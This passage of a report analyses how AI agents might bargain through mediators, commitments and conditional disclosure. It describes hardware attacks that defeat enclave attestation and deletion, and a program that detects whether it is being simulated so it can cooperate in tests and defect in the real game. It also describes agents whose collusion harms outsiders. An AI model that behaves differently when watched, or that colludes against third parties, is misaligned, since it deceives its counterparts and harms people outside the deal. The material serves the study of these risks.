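De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small device that makes a server read old data as if it were new. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, since the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's system, they could also forge attestations. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access to the machine. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under $200 and that a simple software update can't fix the weakness. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop attackers with physical access.

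A company that runs a mediator on its own servers always has physical access to them. Users who worry that the company might cheat would need somebody else to host the program, preferably somebody with no interest in the outcome. Physical access may also undermine deletion. Erasing data usually means overwriting it, so someone who can block writes might be able to preserve data that should have been erased from an agent's memory.

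Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let a dishonest cloud company read protected memory and forge attestations using only software, without physical access. AMD has issued updates for this flaw.

An agent can verify a genuine attestation and still be misled. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker can let a user verify a real enclave while diverting the connection to another machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An agent could therefore verify an honest mediator and then tell an impostor the most its owner would pay.

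A host might also restart a correct program until it drew the message the host wanted. The joint draw described earlier would prevent this if the program had to seal x before the parties named y, and the parties refused a second x. Combining the two methods would also give the parties some protection if the enclave failed, because the host would still have to prove that each message followed from the sealed policy.

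### Proving what a language model will say

Attestation shows which program is running, but users still have to know what that program does. If the code is secret, they can learn very little from its hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses a partial solution in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the secret code and scores it for known weaknesses and hidden backdoors. The attestation ties this score to the code's hash, so anyone who later sees the same hash knows which score applies. Users then have to trust the auditing model, which could miss flaws.

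If the mediator is a language model, publishing its full weights and instructions wouldn't prove that it follows its announced policy. Two users could have both and still not know how often it would output "large" when the sum was 6. They could estimate this by running their own copy thousands of times, which is much faster than waiting for real deals, but the frequency might change with the wording of the documents the model read.

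*AI Identity* (2026) describes a method called SVIP that uses a model's internal activity to show that a particular model produced an output. This would detect a company secretly switching to a cheaper model, but the expected model can still send a message that violates the announced policy.

Many agents also rely on models that run on another company's servers. An enclave can attest to the program that sends the request, but not to how the server handles it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers enclaves, cryptographic proofs and repeating the calculation on several computers, and finds that none is enough for these agents. Enclaves work better when the model is open and runs inside them.

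A mediator could avoid much of this by using the language model only to read the documents and estimate the sum. A short program could then choose the message using the published probabilities. The program should send one of a few fixed messages after a fixed delay, since a model that wrote its own messages could reveal more through its wording or timing. Both sides could read a program that short before agreeing to use it, but they would still have to trust the model's estimate.

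## Agents that commit in return

In the standard theory, the mediator announces its policy first and the agents can only respond. In the fixed-price sale, the buyer gained nothing from the trade-maximising policy but followed it anyway, because refusing would have left it no better off. A buyer that could bind itself in advance might do better by announcing that it would ignore every recommendation unless the mediator disclosed more.

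### Persuasion as an ultimatum game

*Information Bargaining* develops this idea for one sender and one receiver. A signal policy determines what both can expect to earn, so a sender that announces one is like the proposer in an ultimatum game, who offers a division of money. The receiver can accept by responding to the messages or refuse by ignoring them, in which case both get what they would have got with no information.

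In the paper's main example, a professor grades students for an employer. A third of the students are excellent and the rest are weak. The professor gains 1 from every hire. The employer gains 1 from hiring an excellent student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, so without grades it hires nobody. Suppose the professor recommends every excellent student and a fraction η (eta) of the weak ones. If the employer hires everyone the professor recommends, the average payoffs per student are

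(1 + 2η)/3 for the professor and (1 − 2η)/3 for the employer.

The employer is willing to do this as long as η is at most 1/2. A professor that moves first therefore chooses 1/2.

Now the employer moves first and announces that it will hire the recommended students if η is 0, and nobody otherwise. The professor gets 1/3 by complying and nothing by refusing, so it complies.

| Who commits first | η | Professor | Employer |
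|---|---|---|---|
| The professor | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| The employer | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both, without knowing what the other has done | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The employer has to be bound to its threat. If the professor ignored the threat and chose an η of 0.4, the employer would earn 0.07 by following the recommendations and nothing by carrying out the threat, so it would back down if it could. *Information Bargaining* argues that carrying out the threat can still be rational if the two sides meet repeatedly, since doing so now may make the professor more honest later. But if both know which meeting is the last, the professor has nothing to fear in that one, so the argument fails there and then for each earlier meeting in turn.

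The example separates two advantages that the standard theory combines. Having information the employer needs is worth 1/3 to the professor, and moving first is worth another 1/3. The paper says that moving first provides most of the sender's leverage, but in this example the two advantages are worth the same.

A buyer that made the same threat in the fixed-price sale would get full disclosure, because the mediator would rather have trade 30% of the time than never. Letting the buyer commit would therefore make the outcome more equal but lower the total surplus.

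*Information Bargaining* proposes removing the advantage of moving first by having both sides declare their rules simultaneously and revise them until neither wants to change. It doesn't specify how they would revise them, so the proposal alone doesn't predict an outcome. One candidate for the outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no information. In the grading example, this product is (1 − 4η²)/9, which is largest when η is 0. The employer would get the same outcome by moving first, so this example can't be used to tell a fair compromise from a victory for the employer.

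### What the language models did

The researchers tested these predictions on language models told to be rational and to care only about their own payoffs. They designed 87 settings and ran each 12 times. To check whether the models could reason well enough, the researchers compared the results with known solutions in 62 of the settings. Three of the five models failed, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85.

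The new claim is about repeated persuasion, and only six settings test it. In three of them, the sender always makes the proposal. In the other three, a coin toss decides who proposes first, and the two sides then take turns proposing until they agree or the game ends, which has a 10% chance of happening after each round. The table shows the average payoff to whichever side made the final proposal when o3 played both roles.

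| Scenario | Sender always proposes (prediction: 0.67) | Sides take turns (prediction: 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mathematics | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Grading students | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Selling products | 0.66 | 0.36 |

The paper reports correlations with the predictions of 0.94 for o3 and 0.93 for DeepSeek-R1, and concludes that the results support its hypothesis. But with only two predicted values, the correlation will be high whenever the averages in the second column are clearly lower than those in the first, even if they aren't close to 0.33. Two of the three are closer to 0.5, which is what we would expect if the winner of the coin toss simply took its best outcome, worth 2/3 to a sender and 1/3 to a receiver.

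In one published transcript, the sender wins the toss and proposes an η of 0.499, which leaves the receiver about 0.0007, and the receiver accepts. If the receiver had refused, it would have had a 90% chance of making the next proposal. It could then have demanded full disclosure, and the sender would have done best to agree. Refusing was therefore worth about 0.3. The tests support the claim that moving first matters, but they give much weaker evidence that a receiver will use its power to refuse.

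### Agreeing on a policy together

The parties could also choose the signal policy jointly. In *Information agreements*, Aköz and Samsonov study several parties that want to influence one receiver. Each party can veto any proposed policy. If they don't all agree, a default policy applies, which may disclose all, some or none of the information.

The main result assumes that the parties care only about what the receiver does, and that the receiver always has a single best action under the default policy. A policy that benefits every party then exists if and only if some lottery over the receiver's actions would give every party more than the default. Each action in the lottery must be the receiver's best choice at some belief, but those beliefs don't have to average to the prior. The parties can keep the default policy most of the time and mix in a little of the lottery. This requires small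 changes to the receiver's other beliefs, but its actions stay the same because it wasn't close to indifferent.

For example, suppose voters think the Centrist party is best with probability 0.8, and the Left and Right parties with probability 0.1 each. Voters elect whichever party they think is most likely to be best. Left gets 3 if it wins, 1 if the Centrists win and 0 if Right wins, and Right's payoffs mirror these. If Left and Right don't cooperate, the campaign reveals the truth and each gets 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1 on average. A lottery with equal chances for all three parties would give Left and Right 1.33 each on average, so a beneficial agreement must exist.

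One such agreement is to promote an expert who always endorses Left when Left is best and Right when Right is best. When the Centrists are best, the expert endorses Left and Right one time in eight each, and the Centrists otherwise. An endorsement of Left is correct half the time, which is just enough for voters to follow it. Left and Right each win 20% of the time and get 1.2 on average.

Agreement is impossible only when the parties' interests are exactly opposed. If a Centrist victory were worth 1.5 to each of them instead of 1, their payoffs would add up to 3 whoever won, so neither could gain without the other losing. If it were worth more than 1.5, they would agree to reveal nothing, so that the Centrists always won.

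The voters lose from the deal with the expert. With full information, they always elect the best party. With the expert, they do so 80% of the time, no more often than if they had no information and always voted Centrist.

Aköz and Samsonov describe this agreement as robust, meaning that neither party would want to reveal more after an endorsement. That seems to be wrong for these payoffs. Once the expert has endorsed Left, Right expects to get 0. If Right revealed the truth, there would be an even chance that the Centrists were best, so Right would get 0.5 on average. Their general robustness theorem assumes that each party would rather the other party won than that neither did, which is not the case here. Left and Right would therefore have to agree on the expert and also bind themselves to silence.

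In another application, closer to the sales in this report, an online platform that earns a commission and a regulator that wants to protect consumers negotiate over what sellers may learn about buyers. Aköz and Samsonov show that a policy cannot be improved for both sides exactly when every buyer buys. In the earlier example with values of 1, 2 and 3, a seller with no information charges 2 and loses the buyers with value 1, so the two negotiators could share the missing 1/3 of surplus. But if existing rules let the platform tell sellers whether a buyer's value is 1 or more than 1, sellers charge the first group 1 and the second group 2, and everyone buys. Any further change would only move money from one side to the other.

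### Disclosing only to agents that reciprocate

Agents that can read each other's programs may not need a mediator. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could solve the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to agents with private information. Each agent submits a device that determines the agent's action and who receives its private information, based on the other agents' devices. The device can disclose everything to agents whose devices will do the same, and punish the others while disclosing nothing to them.

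Their theorem says that an outcome can occur in equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each agent, whatever its private information, at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the second condition. The theorem makes several strong assumptions:

- Agents can prove their private information and can't fake it.
- Each device can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the other devices.
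- The agents start with the same prior and share a source of randomness that they all trust.

Agents no longer need an incentive to report honestly, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit no longer applies. In the earlier example with uniform values, the two sides' devices could disclose their values to each other and trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value was higher. The buyer with value 0.6 and the seller with value 0.4, who missed a deal under the 1/4 rule, would trade at 0.5. An agent that refused to disclose its value could not trade.

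However, an AI agent can prove only what it knows, so owners could bring back the incentive problem by misstating their values to their own agents, as in the shrinking-interval procedure. The theorem helps most when the agent can prove the fact itself, such as the condition of a machine or the contents of a dataset.

The theorem also doesn't predict which of the many possible outcomes will occur. Agents designed by different companies might aim for different outcomes, each efficient and arguably fair, and punish each other as a result.

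### When disclosing to everyone is not enough

An agent that can prove something will often do so unconditionally, because others will treat its silence as bad news. DiGiovanni and Clifton use an example about war to show why this sometimes fails. An earlier version of their paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), works through the example in general symbols.

For example, suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 1, and war would reduce each one's payoff by 0.1. B is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30% chance. A doesn't know which and makes one offer. A weak B would accept 0.2, but a strong B would accept nothing below 0.6. Offering 0.2 gives A 0.5 on average, compared with 0.4 for offering 0.6, so A makes the low offer and fights whenever B is strong.

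B could let A's inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose an attack there would reduce B's payoff by 0.15. After the inspection, A would offer a strong B 0.6, the same as B expects from war, and then attack the weak point. B would end up with 0.45, so it keeps the inspectors out.

A conditional device lets B admit inspectors only if A has bound itself to offer a strong B 0.65 and not to exploit the weak point. A strong B then gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and A gets 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it expects from fighting. A weak B can't claim the larger offer because the inspection would reveal that it is weak.

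B wouldn't need this device if it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. A mediator that inspected everything and reported only B's strength would also prevent the war. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI agents to face the same difficulty if they can prove one fact about themselves only by sharing all their source code or every parameter of a neural network.

Even an agent that can choose exactly what to disclose may need to attach conditions to its disclosure. Suppose two firms bid for a prize in an all-pay auction, where both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In an equilibrium where neither discloses its value, a firm with a value of 0.6 bids 0.18, wins 60% of the time and has an expected gain of 0.18. If the firms had devices that compared their values, the firm with the lower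 value could bid nothing and the other almost nothing. The expected gain of the firm with a value of 0.6 would then be nearly 0.36, but anyone who collected the bids would lose almost all of their average revenue of 1/3. "Efficient" here means efficient for the agents with devices, and their cooperation may harm outsiders, as it harmed the voters in the election.

### Checking a mediator or checking each other

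| Arrangement | What the others need to verify |
|---|---|
| Only the mediator commits | Its messages follow the announced policy |
| The receiver commits first | It will ignore the messages if the policy falls short, even at a cost to itself |
| The parties agree on a policy | The policy is in force, and no party discloses more on its own |
| Agents disclose conditionally | The code each agent shows really controls it, and what it discloses is true |

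The last arrangement is the hardest to verify because an agent's program includes everything that affects how it bargains, while a mediator's policy can be a few lines of code. Whoever reads the agent's program may also learn its private information before disclosing anything in return.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information, so that the agent can show one without the other. Alternatively, agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only what the devices had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton say this requires no mediator, since the agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions. But the agents would still have to trust the box, just as users of a mediator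 must trust the hardware it runs on.

A device that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is also impractical, because a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that runs the other agent's program to see what it would do. The other program may do the same, so the simulations could continue forever. To prevent this, the programs have a small chance at each level of disclosing and cooperating without checking, and shared randomness makes them do so together. The programs must be unable to detect how many levels deep they are. Otherwise, a program could cooperate when simulated and then defect in the real game.

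A cheat can gain slightly from the unconditional cooperation. If the chance of such cooperation is 1% at each level, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. In their 2023 paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that no existing AI system or human institution had the transparency and ability to commit that the theorem requires. They also doubted that separately trained agents could understand commitments hidden in each other's neural networks unless the agents' developers coordinated.

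### Refusing to find out

Commitments can also make conflict more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AIs could lock in incompatible demands. This happens in the last row of the grading table, where the professor and the employer both commit and get nothing.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026), published by the same group, describes what agents do before they have fully committed. They can bind themselves to part of a strategy, spend time preparing, or open and close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments.

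An agent might close a channel to protect itself from the other side's first move. Suppose the employer plans to insist on an η of 0 but can't yet prove that it will. If it learns that the professor has already committed to an η just below 1/2, its best response is to give in. If it can't learn this until it has made its own commitment, the professor's commitment can't influence its decision.

The professor has to believe that the channel is closed. If it thinks the channel is closed with probability r, committing to an η just below 1/2 earns it about (1 − r) × 2/3 on average, while full disclosure always earns it 1/3. It will choose full disclosure only if r is above 1/2. Convincing the professor may be difficult, because an agent can easily prove that it has received a message but not that it hasn't. An agent running on isolated hardware with no incoming connection might be able to prove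 that it hasn't.

DiGiovanni notes that closing a channel is risky because the other side may do the same. If the professor has also stopped listening, neither learns of the other's demand in time to change its own.

The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. DiGiovanni doesn't expect relaxing these assumptions to change which ways of preventing conflict are most promising. Unlike the theorem on conditional disclosure, the model doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so they may misjudge each other and end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

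DiGiovanni's example of a channel is a trusted third party's server, which suggests that a mediator could also collect both sides' commitments and reveal them only once it had both. Neither side could then gain by committing first, and neither would need to stop listening to protect itself. But the two demands could still be incompatible, unless the mediator also let the agents revise them before they became binding.
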